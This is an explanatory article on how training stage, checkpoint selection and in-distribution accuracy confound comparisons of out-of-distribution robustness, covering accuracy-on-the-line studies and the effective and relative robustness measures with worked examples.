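# How training stage and in-distribution error affect comparisons of out-of-distribution robustness

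## Why can a direct comparison of out-of-distribution scores mislead?

Machine-learning models usually make more mistakes on data that differ from their training data. A diagnostic model, for example, may lose accuracy on scans from a hospital that supplied none of its training cases. Researchers who propose a new training method therefore often test its models on such data and rank the method against others by the score. This ranking can easily mislead, because the score depends partly on how well the model does on familiar data and how long it was trained, and two methods seldom match on either.

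### Training a model and deciding when to stop

Developers usually divide their data into three parts, as described in Grosse's *Lecture 9*, a set of course notes from the University of Toronto. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose settings, such as the size of the network or the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's parameters). They use the test set once, at the end, to measure the result. If they consult the test set while still making choices, they will drift towards a model that suits those particular examples, and the test score will overstate how well the model does on new ones.

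The score can be an accuracy or a loss. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones give an accuracy of 80%. Loss measures how far each prediction is from the right answer, and it is what training reduces. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

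Loss and accuracy can therefore disagree about whether a model is improving. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gets eight of ten examples right. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 on each of those eight and 0.4 on each of the other two, so its average loss is 0.47. After more training, it gets nine right, with a probability of 0.99 on each, but gives the correct label only 0.001 on the tenth. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the loss also rises, to 0.70. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. With repeated passes through the same examples, task performance kept improving while the loss on validation examples rose. A developer who picks the stopping point by loss may stop much earlier than one who picks it by accuracy.

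Training adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Each adjustment is a step, and each pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. A single run may produce dozens of checkpoints, each a working model with its own scores.

Error on the training set normally keeps falling throughout training. Error on held-out data falls at first but may then rise, because the model has begun to fit chance patterns in the training set. Grosse gives the example of a set of handwritten digits in which pixel number 122 happens to be on in every 9 and off in every other digit. A network can learn to identify every 9 in the training set from that pixel, without learning what a 9 looks like. This is called overfitting. A standard remedy is early stopping,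 in which the developer ends training when the validation score stops improving, or goes back to the best checkpoint.

Because the validation score fluctuates between measurements, developers commonly wait for several epochs without progress before they stop training. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls this rule the patience criterion. According to the chapter, early stopping matters most when labels are noisy or inherently uncertain, as in predicting which patients will die, and tends to help little when the classes separate cleanly. The rule can still end a run too soon, because more epochs sometimes reduce the error on new data even after the model fits its training data perfectly. In the extreme case, known as grokking, the model performs well on held-out data only long after that point.

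Few developers train a large model from scratch for every task. They start with a model pre-trained on a large general dataset, such as all of English Wikipedia, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a specific task, such as answering medical queries. Fine-tuning often uses only hundreds or thousands of examples, and it has its own epochs, checkpoints and stopping point.

### Familiar data and shifted data

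Grosse states the assumption required for a held-out test set to predict performance on new data: the training and test data come from the same distribution, meaning the same underlying source of examples. Data that meet this condition are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). If a faulty scanner had switched on pixel 122 in every 9 it processed, an ID test set from that scanner would contain the same quirk. The network that reads the pixel would score well on that test set, and only digits from another scanner would expose the problem.

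The usual reference in image recognition is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models on the ordinary test set and on shifted ones. The shifted sets included ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. All 78 standard models, those with no special robustness technique, scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. People do about equally well on both, which suggests that the new photographs are not simply harder.

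*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is a similar study in language. Most of its models learned from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and were then tested on questions about Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and New York Times articles, and on a dozen other datasets. Nearly all of the more than 350 models did worse on these datasets than on SQuAD. For a fine-tuned model, ID and OOD are relative to the fine-tuning data. The pre-training data may well have contained product reviews, so the model may have been trained on that kind of text before the OOD test.

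### Models A and B

Suppose model A scores 90% on ID test data and 83% on OOD data, while model B, trained with a different method, scores 80% and 72%. Comparing only the OOD scores, where A leads by 11 points, could mislead us into concluding that A's method is more robust.

The scores do not establish that A is more robust than B. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% ID accuracy typically reach 72% on these shifted data, and those with 90% typically reach 83%. Then A and B are both typical, and A's lead is what we would expect from its ten extra points of ID accuracy. Comparing each model's drop in accuracy under the shift does not solve the problem. A loses 7 points and B loses 8, but on this trend those are the normal losses at their levels of ID accuracy.

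B may also have had less training. Perhaps its developers stopped after three epochs, while A's continued for thirty. With more training, B might have reached 90% and 86%, or it might have stayed at 80%. We can't tell which from the four scores.

Statisticians call a comparison confounded when another quantity differs between the things being compared and also affects the outcome, so that its effect is mistaken for theirs. ID accuracy can confound a comparison of OOD scores because OOD accuracy tends to rise with it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern across a wide range of models and shifts, and Taori and colleagues write that standard accuracy "acts as a confounder". Training stage can also confound the comparison. It affects OOD accuracy through ID accuracy, which usually rises during training, and it can also have a separate effect, since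 a model's performance on shifted data may keep changing after its ID accuracy has levelled off. Matching models on ID accuracy therefore does not match them on training stage, or the reverse. Two runs of ten epochs can end at different ID accuracies, and two checkpoints with the same ID accuracy can come from the start of one run and the end of another.

Training stage can have a large effect on out-of-distribution scores. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained language model, on worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and other subjects. After one epoch, the model was substantially better at mathematics, only slightly better at science and coding, and worse at following instructions. After eight epochs, it was well ahead of the original model on all of these. Its score on graduate-level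 science questions rose from 44.1% before fine-tuning to 63.3%, and its instruction-following score rose from 64.2% to 68.9%. Anyone who compared methods using the one-epoch checkpoint would have attributed the weak out-of-distribution results to the method, when they were due to stopping training early.

Ren and colleagues also ran a test that shows how hard it is to say when two runs are at the same stage. Both runs took 640 steps with a batch size of 32, but one made eight passes over about 2,500 examples and the other made one pass over about 20,000. The run with repeated passes scored 59.9% on the science questions, which are OOD, and the single-pass run scored 46.8%. The runs also differed in ID accuracy, scoring 61.7% and 48.0% on a mathematics competition that counts as ID here.

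Whether to control for ID accuracy depends on the purpose of the comparison. A method may raise OOD accuracy because it produces better models overall, and comparing models at equal ID accuracy would then hide a real benefit.

### Three questions that need different comparisons

Discussions of robustness often confuse three questions: which finished model to deploy, which method is more robust at a given ID accuracy, and which method is better when each is evaluated at its best checkpoint.

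A direct comparison is the right one for choosing a model to deploy. The developer tests each model on data like those it will be used on and picks the one with the higher score. With the invented numbers, that is A, whatever the reason for its lead. It doesn't help a hospital that B does well for a model with its ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues point out that a technique can make a model more robust than others with the same ID accuracy while lowering its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data, and nobody would want to deploy such a model.

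To find out which method yields more OOD accuracy for a given ID accuracy, researchers have to compare the methods at equal ID accuracy. They can take an earlier checkpoint of A that scored 80% on ID data and compare its OOD score with B's 72%. Or they can compute what Taori and colleagues call effective robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same ID score. If A's earlier checkpoint scored 69% on OOD data, B's method would be better in this comparison, but A would still be the model to deploy.

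Awadalla and colleagues found a real example of this with models that used in-context learning, where the model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and its parameters stay fixed. The best of these models did about as well on the shifted datasets as the best fine-tuned model, although the fine-tuned model was more than 10 points better on SQuAD. Someone who cared only about average accuracy on the shifted questions could have chosen either model, but the in-context learning model did clearly better on those questions relative to its ID accuracy.

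Matching models on ID accuracy also has weaknesses. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks and found that, on some pairs of datasets, models with very similar ID accuracy differed widely on the shifted data. A single matched comparison on such a pair proves little about the methods. A mid-run checkpoint also differs from a finished model with the same score, because training schedules commonly lower the learning rate towards the end. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, warn that this can cause the ranking of two optimizers (the algorithms that compute the parameter updates) to flip during a run. They studied ordinary language-model pre-training, not shifted data, but the same problem arises when researchers compare A in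 the middle of its run with B at the end of its own.

Someone choosing a method for future models has a different concern, because they can train with B's method for longer than B's developers did. The relevant comparison is between the two methods at their own best checkpoints, after full training runs and equally careful tuning. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also recommends setting a budget before judging which method is better, because comparisons based on equal training data, equal computation and equal time to reach a target measure different things.

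The result then depends heavily on the rule for picking the checkpoint. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a study of models that recognize physical activities from phone data, compares picking the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on the source data with picking the one with the best accuracy on the unseen target data. The source rule often selected later checkpoints, when accuracy on the target data had already stagnated or begun to decline. Most of the checkpoints that were best on the target data came well before the end of training. A developer without labelled data from the new setting can use only the source rule, so that rule better indicates how a method will perform in practice. The target rule gives an upper bound on the target accuracy that any selection rule could get from the same run.

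Picking the best of many checkpoints also inflates the reported score if the same examples are used to pick the checkpoint and report its score, since some checkpoint will do well on them by luck. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this inflation by splitting the evaluation examples into halves, choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on both. More checkpoints give more chances of a lucky score, so a method with fifty saved checkpoints can beat an equally good one with five.

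## How closely does out-of-distribution accuracy follow in-distribution accuracy, and does longer training change the relation?

To judge whether a model is unusually robust, we need to know what OOD accuracy is normal for a model with its ID accuracy. On many image datasets, we can answer this precisely because hundreds of models lie close to a single line in a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. Further training moves a network along that line. On other datasets, the models don't lie near a line, or whether they do depends on when training stops.

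### The remade test sets

The pattern first appeared in a study of whether years of tuning image classifiers against the same few test sets had inflated their scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They had published a first version of the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2018.

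Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. The order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on an old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one. If overfitting to the old test images had caused the drop, we would expect recent improvements on the old test sets to shrink or vanish on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models.

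### Miller and colleagues' 3,000 models

In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested how general the pattern was, which careful copies of two test sets could not show. They trained more than 3,000 models and, counting saved checkpoints, ran about 100,000 evaluations. The models included modern neural networks and much older methods, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other.

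They did not plot the raw accuracies, because accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, and a straight line with a slope other than one can leave that range. For example, model A from the previous section has 90% ID and 83% OOD accuracy, and model B has 80% and 72%. The line through them has a slope of 1.1 and gives an OOD accuracy of −5% for a model with 10% ID accuracy.

The probit transform avoids this. It replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 98% becomes about 2, and the value grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The fitted line is then

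Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, a is the slope and b is the intercept. For A and B, a is about 0.84 and b about −0.13. A model with 10% ID accuracy should now get 11% on the shifted data, and one with 95% should get 90%. The logit transform, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for an accuracy p, works about equally well.

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, but it can understate how much the probit transform improves the fit. For 66 ImageNet models from the 2019 study, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) reports an R² of 0.988 with raw accuracies and 0.998 with the probit transform. The transform reduced the largest error from 4.4 points to about 1 point.

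The fits that Miller and colleagues obtained on the probit scale were as follows:

| Training data (ID) | Shifted data (OOD) | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Remade test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Second remade test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Photographs from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
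| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C brightness | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Remade test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects OOD | Background textures behind rendered objects | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS OOD | Later satellite images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pre-trained models | iWildCam-WILDS OOD | New wildlife cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
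| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | iWildCam-WILDS OOD | New wildlife cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Noisy measurement may partly explain the weaker fits on iWildCam. The score averages over animal species, weighting rare and common ones equally, and many species have ten or fewer test images.

### Checkpoints from every epoch

To test whether training stage matters, Miller and colleagues also trained ResNets, a standard family of image networks, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 after every epoch. The checkpoints fell on the same line as the other models, with an R² of 0.99. Early stopping therefore moved a network only along this line. Changing the learning rate or network depth had the same effect, as did shrinking the training set, even to 1,000 of the 50,000 images.

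They repeated the every-epoch test on three more shifts. R² was above 0.99 for CINIC-10 and artificial fog. On FMoW-WILDS, where runs lasted 70 epochs, R² was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy. They also list YCB-Objects among the datasets where training duration makes no difference, but the detailed results for it vary only the amount of training data.

On shifts like these, we can correct for a difference in training stage without retraining either model. If B's developers stopped training early and its method follows the common line, training B until it matches A's ID accuracy should also raise its OOD accuracy to about A's. B's lower OOD score would then not be evidence against its method.

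The test can't exclude small effects of training stage. R² is high whenever the points cover a wide range of accuracies, and a run that starts near chance covers a very wide range, so a drift of a point or two late in training would barely reduce R². Such a drift would also be hard to detect on CIFAR-10.2, which has only 2,000 test images. At 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.6 points. Published rankings often depend on differences of that size.

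When some training labels are wrong, the stopping point can determine whether OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) includes an experiment on this with satellite images from the FMoW collection. With clean labels, the two accuracies showed the usual linear relation. With noisy labels, the relation failed for networks that had fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, but persisted when early stopping kept the networks from fitting the noise. Two groups who trained on the same noisy data but stopped at different times could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether ID accuracy is a guide to OOD accuracy.

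### Shifts without a single line

Camelyon17-WILDS is the clearest exception in the 2021 study. The task is to detect tumour tissue in small patches from images of lymph-node slides. The training patches come from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the OOD patches come from ten slides at another hospital. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance on this task) to 95%.

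Random variation between runs does not explain the spread. When Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results, R² was 0.39, almost the same as the 0.40 for single runs. The stopping rule mattered much more. R² rose to 0.77 when they stopped each run by its score on ID validation data, but was only 0.46 when they used a separate set of OOD validation data. Here, unlike on CIFAR-10, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy depends on when training ends. Miller and colleagues leave the reason open.

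The test set may be part of the problem. Patches from the same slide share the same staining and imaging, so 85,054 patches from ten slides provide far less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated patches would. Miller and colleagues simulated this repetition in an airplane-versus-cat classification task by creating 10,000 test images from altered copies of a smaller set of originals. The linear fit was poor with one or two originals per class and much better with hundreds, with R² rising from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less. R² was 0.89 even with only two original training images per class.

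Randomly changing the colours of the training patches to mimic differences in staining between hospitals also made the relation between ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 closer to linear. R² was 0.77 for single runs and 0.95 for averages over ten runs. All of these models had high ID accuracy, though, so we don't know whether less accurate models would fall on the same line.

The linear relation also breaks down under some artificial corruptions. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise, a random speckle that is independent in every pixel, to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) also reports a weak relation for Gaussian noise, in networks with 50% to 95% of their weights pruned. Across three types of pruning, the average R² was between 0.10 and 0.47 for Gaussian noise, compared with 0.89 to 0.97 for changes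 in brightness. The relation also broke down for pixelated images.

On iWildCam, models pre-trained on ImageNet fall on a different line from those trained from scratch, and among the pre-trained models the line also shifts with weight decay, a setting that penalizes large weights. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW-WILDS, fine-tuned ImageNet models were more accurate both in and out of distribution but stayed on the same line as models without pre-training. Miller and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new wildlife cameras but add little for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

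A flawed ID test can also hide a relation. An earlier version of iWildCam split photographs randomly between the training set and the ID test set. Wildlife cameras shoot in bursts, so the ID test set contained near-copies of training images. Fine-tuned models all had similarly high ID scores, while their OOD scores varied widely. The newer version splits the photographs by date and shows a much clearer trend between ID and OOD scores.

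Such exceptions may be common. In 2022, Wenzel and colleagues examined 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found a clear positive linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy in only some of them. In the others, models with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, all the models failed on the shifted data regardless of their ID accuracy, or there was no visible relation. Still, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure they could compute from a single dataset. They never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, although other studies have since found cases where it does.

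### Explanations of the line

Recht and colleagues proposed a simple account in which every image has a hardness and every model has a skill. In a simplified version, hardness is normally distributed, and a model classifies an image correctly whenever its skill exceeds the image's hardness. On the probit scale, a model's accuracy is then its skill minus the average hardness, divided by the standard deviation of hardness. A new test set changes the average and the standard deviation but not the models' skills, so plotting the models' probit-scaled accuracies on the two test sets against each other must give a straight line. It is unclear what hardness corresponds to in real images, so it is difficult to predict which shifts will produce a line.

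Miller and colleagues instead start with a model of the data, in which each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The class averages are μ and −μ, and each number has random noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by a list of weights θ, adds up the results, and uses the sign of the total to choose a class. On the probit scale, its ID accuracy is θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. This is the distance from a class average to the classifier's boundary, in units of σ.

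The shift multiplies the class average by α and the noise by γ, and adds a push of size β in a random direction Δ. The classifier's OOD accuracy on the probit scale becomes

(α/γ) × (ID accuracy on the probit scale) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The second term depends on how closely the random push lines up with the classifier's weights. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Without this term, the relation is a straight line with slope α/γ. With the simulation's values of α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should get about 82% on the shifted data.

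For linear classifiers, this derivation also explains why checkpoints stay on the line. It requires only that the weights be independent of the direction of the shift, which is true of weights learned purely from ID data, whether training lasts one epoch or 300. Pre-training on other data can break this independence because those data may contain information about the shift.

Whether classifiers stay on the line also depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose the ID noise is stronger in some directions than in others. If the shift scales all of this noise by the same factor, the classifiers stay on the line. They no longer do if the shift adds equal noise in every direction, because the added noise most harms classifiers that rely on directions with little ID noise. Two classifiers, or two checkpoints, can then have the same ID accuracy and different OOD accuracy.

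For the theory to predict a line, the OOD covariance (how much the inputs vary, and vary together) must be a constant multiple of the ID covariance. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the independent speckle with noise that had the same covariance as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters for noise, but we can't yet use the theory to predict whether an unfamiliar real-world shift will show a line.

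Mania and Sra rely on the similarity of models' mistakes and make no assumption about the shape of the data. For each pair of models, they calculate the probability that the less accurate one is right on an image where the more accurate one is wrong. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent mistakes, this would happen on 14% of images. Among the 66 ImageNet models, the probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of them, so a better model gets right most of the images that a weaker one does, as well as some others.

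In the extreme case, three models have 60%, 70% and 80% ID accuracy, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The second model also gets right a further 10% of the ID images, and the third gets right another 10% beyond that. If images like those in the two added batches are about equally common in the shifted data, each step up in ID accuracy raises OOD accuracy by about the same amount, and the models lie near a line.

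Mania and Sra show that neither similar mistakes nor a moderate shift is enough alone to keep the models' accuracies close to a line. If the shift makes images like the first batch four times as common and removes those like the second, the three models could score 50%, 90% and 90%. If the shift is no larger than that from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 but the models make independent mistakes, they could score 65%, 57% and 83%. When both conditions hold and the models have the 5% level of disagreement typical of ImageNet models, Mania and Sra calculate that a line would pass within 4.2 points of all three.

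Mania and Sra applied the argument to finished models, but it should also apply to checkpoints, as long as later checkpoints still classify correctly most of the examples that earlier ones did. A network that starts to memorize wrong labels may get many of those examples wrong, which would fit the failure of the linear relation on noisy satellite images. Mania and Sra do not explain why separately trained models make such similar mistakes.

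### What a line reveals about robustness

OOD accuracy can rise in a straight line with in-distribution accuracy even when the benchmark doesn't test whether models have learned the right features. Suppose image classifiers recognize cows partly by the grass around them. If the cows in the OOD test set also stand on grass, the models that use grass best may score highest on both sets. The two accuracies could then follow a line even though every model would fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

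Grass is a spurious cue here, since it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Colour is a similar cue in ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three groups of images, where the link between colour and label has the same direction in two groups and the opposite direction in the third. Standard methods had high accuracy on the first two groups and poor accuracy on the third, so the models would have seemed robust if tested only on the first two.

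Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one spurious-correlation benchmark often did badly on another, and that some of these benchmarks did not meaningfully measure a method's performance. They advise developers to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem. The choice of benchmark also matters when comparing methods at equal ID accuracy. Good performance on a remade ImageNet test set is evidence of robustness to small changes in how people collect photographs, but the same method may still fail when a cue reverses.

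### Loss in language models

Language models show a similar regularity when researchers compare losses. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. For each type of model and training set, they used 200 to 800 checkpoints from different model sizes, random seeds and points in training. The results followed a curve of the form

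test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on those data could reach on the text and on the test questions, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curve held even on a set of hard science questions where one type of model never did better than chance, so it can track progress that accuracy doesn't register.

Checkpoints trained on different amounts of text lay on the same curve, much as the CIFAR-10 checkpoints lay on the same line. Model size and optimization settings made almost no difference, and even switching from Llama to Mamba, two architectures that process text very differently, had little effect. Changing the pre-training data, however, moved the whole curve.

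Two of the Llama models had the same average loss, 3.58, across five sets of general text but different test losses. Both had 417 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had a test loss of 4.04, while the one trained on C4, a broader collection of web pages, had a test loss of 4.78. A Mamba model trained on C4 had similar losses to the C4 Llama, with 3.61 on general text and 4.75 on the test. Equal loss on general text is therefore a reasonable basis for comparing architectures trained on the same data, but it can mislead when the training data differ.

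On some datasets, the curve fits less well at the start of training, when losses are highest, so comparisons that include very early checkpoints need more care. The longest runs of the 420-million-parameter models ended after 8.4 billion tokens, the recommended amount for that size under a standard rule, so they don't show what happens with much longer training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also studied only conventional pre-training. They cite 2024 work in which gradually adding layers to a model during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy on other tasks.

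## How is robustness measured at equal in-distribution accuracy?

Two models rarely have exactly the same in-distribution accuracy, so researchers often compare their effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020.

### Calculating effective robustness

For a model f, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

where acc_ID and acc_OOD are the model's accuracies on the two test sets, and β is the baseline trend, which turns an ID accuracy into an expected OOD accuracy. A model with no special robustness should have a ρ of about zero. They obtain β as follows:

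1. Choose the baseline models. Taori and colleagues used their 78 standard models, which had learned only from the usual ImageNet training set.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on the ID and OOD test sets, using only the classes that the two sets share. ObjectNet, for example, has 113 classes in common with ImageNet.
3. Convert every accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a line to the logits by linear regression, which gives a slope w and an intercept b.
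5. For any new model, take the logit of its ID accuracy, multiply by w, add b, and convert the result back to an accuracy. In one formula, β(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·logit(x) + b)).

The final subtraction is in percentage points, so ρ has the same units as accuracy.

We earlier supposed that models A and B were both typical for their ID accuracy. Suppose instead that a fit to ordinary models gives logit(OOD) = 0.9 × logit(ID) − 0.5. The calculation is then:

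| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Logit of ID accuracy | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 × logit − 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.75 |
| Expected OOD accuracy | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Actual OOD accuracy | 83% | 72% |
| Effective robustness | +1.6 points | +4.1 points |

B has the higher effective robustness, although A is 11 points better on the shifted data. B's method may be the better one to develop further, because a model with 90% ID accuracy and B's margin of 4.1 points would score 85.5% on the shifted data, which is higher than A's score. We can't tell from the four accuracies whether B would keep that margin as its ID accuracy rose.

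*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the raw gap between ID and OOD accuracy among the metrics for language models. By this metric, A would be slightly more robust, since it loses 7 points and B loses 8. But on our new baseline, an ordinary model loses 8.6 points at 90% ID accuracy and 12.1 points at 80%, so B's loss is much smaller than normal for a model with its ID accuracy.

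When two models have the same ID accuracy, the baseline doesn't affect their comparison, because both have the same expected score. The further apart two models' ID accuracies are, the more the comparison depends on the baseline's slope.

### Relative robustness

A model's effective robustness can rise while its OOD accuracy falls. Suppose a robustness technique produced B from a model with 88% ID and 78% OOD accuracy. Our baseline predicts 78.5% OOD accuracy for the original model, so the technique would have raised effective robustness from −0.5 to +4.1 points while lowering OOD accuracy by 6 points.

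To detect this, Taori and colleagues also calculate relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention brings:

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

where f is the original model and f′ is the model with the intervention. In the example, τ is −6 points.

Relative robustness is not enough by itself either, because anything that makes a model better overall can raise it. Suppose more training moves a model along our baseline from 80% to 90% ID accuracy. Its OOD accuracy rises from 67.9% to 81.4%, so τ is +13.5 points. But ρ remains zero, because the model is no more robust than other models with the same ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore count a robustness intervention as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

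τ measures the effect of the intervention only if the original model f and f′ had comparable training. If developers train f′ for thirty epochs but f for only three, τ also includes the benefit of the extra twenty-seven.

### Which interventions passed in 2020

Taori and colleagues evaluated their 204 models under 213 test conditions. They included standard models, models with robustness techniques, and models trained on much more data than the ImageNet training set. The techniques included training on distorted images and adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to fool the model.

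On ImageNetV2, hardly any robustness technique helped much. The main exceptions were some models trained on extra data, and their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which used 300 million extra images, had 1.1, meaning it lost 7.5 points of accuracy under the shift instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had −0.2, so extra data did not always help.

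Taori and colleagues found that training on less ImageNet data changed accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNetV2. They trained models on as little as one thirty-second of the images and, in another test, on only 125 of the classes. They suggest that the diversity or quality of extra training data may matter more than its quantity, or that more data may help only once a dataset is already very large.

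Some techniques did better on images from video. Two of the datasets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, contain sets of nearly identical neighbouring frames. In the single-frame test, the model classifies one frame from each set. In the worst-frame test, it fails if it misclassifies that frame or any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. The table includes results from these tests and from ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

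| Intervention | Test | ρ (points) | τ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, average of ResNet50 models | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | +4.3 | −8.5 |
| Adversarial training, average of ResNet50 models | YTBB-Robust, worst frame | +3.9 | −0.7 |
| Training on greyscale images | YTBB-Robust, single frame | +6.9 | +1.8 |
| Training on JPEG-compressed images | YTBB-Robust, single frame | +5.4 | +6.3 |
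| Training on images with Gaussian noise | YTBB-Robust, single frame | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | ImageNet-R | +22.7 | +5.7 |

Adversarial training shows why the second measure is necessary. Adversarially trained models were clearly above the baseline on the worst-frame tests, but on average they were less accurate than the ordinary ResNet50. An intervention can also pass on one shift and fail on another. Training on JPEG-compressed images met both requirements on single YouTube frames, but the same model had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNetV2.

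Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between models' robustness on YouTube clips and their accuracy on images with altered colours. When Taori and colleagues controlled for ID accuracy, they found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. The earlier correlations were probably higher partly because models with higher ID accuracy do better on both tests. Taori and colleagues also used more carefully checked video frames, which may explain some of the difference.

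A model trained on images with altered colour saturation provides more direct evidence. It lost only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12 points for the ordinary model. On video, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

### How far to trust a difference

An estimate of effective robustness contains sampling error from both the ID and OOD test sets. An error in a model's OOD accuracy changes the estimate directly, and an error in its ID accuracy changes the OOD accuracy we expect of it. If A and B's ID and OOD test sets each contain 2,000 images, B's effective robustness of 4.1 points has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.9 points. B's 2.5-point lead over A has a margin of about ±3.9 points if the errors are independent, so B may not be more robust than A. With 10,000 images in each set, the margin on the lead would shrink to about ±1.7 points. Testing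 both models on the same images usually reduces it further, because models tend to make similar mistakes.

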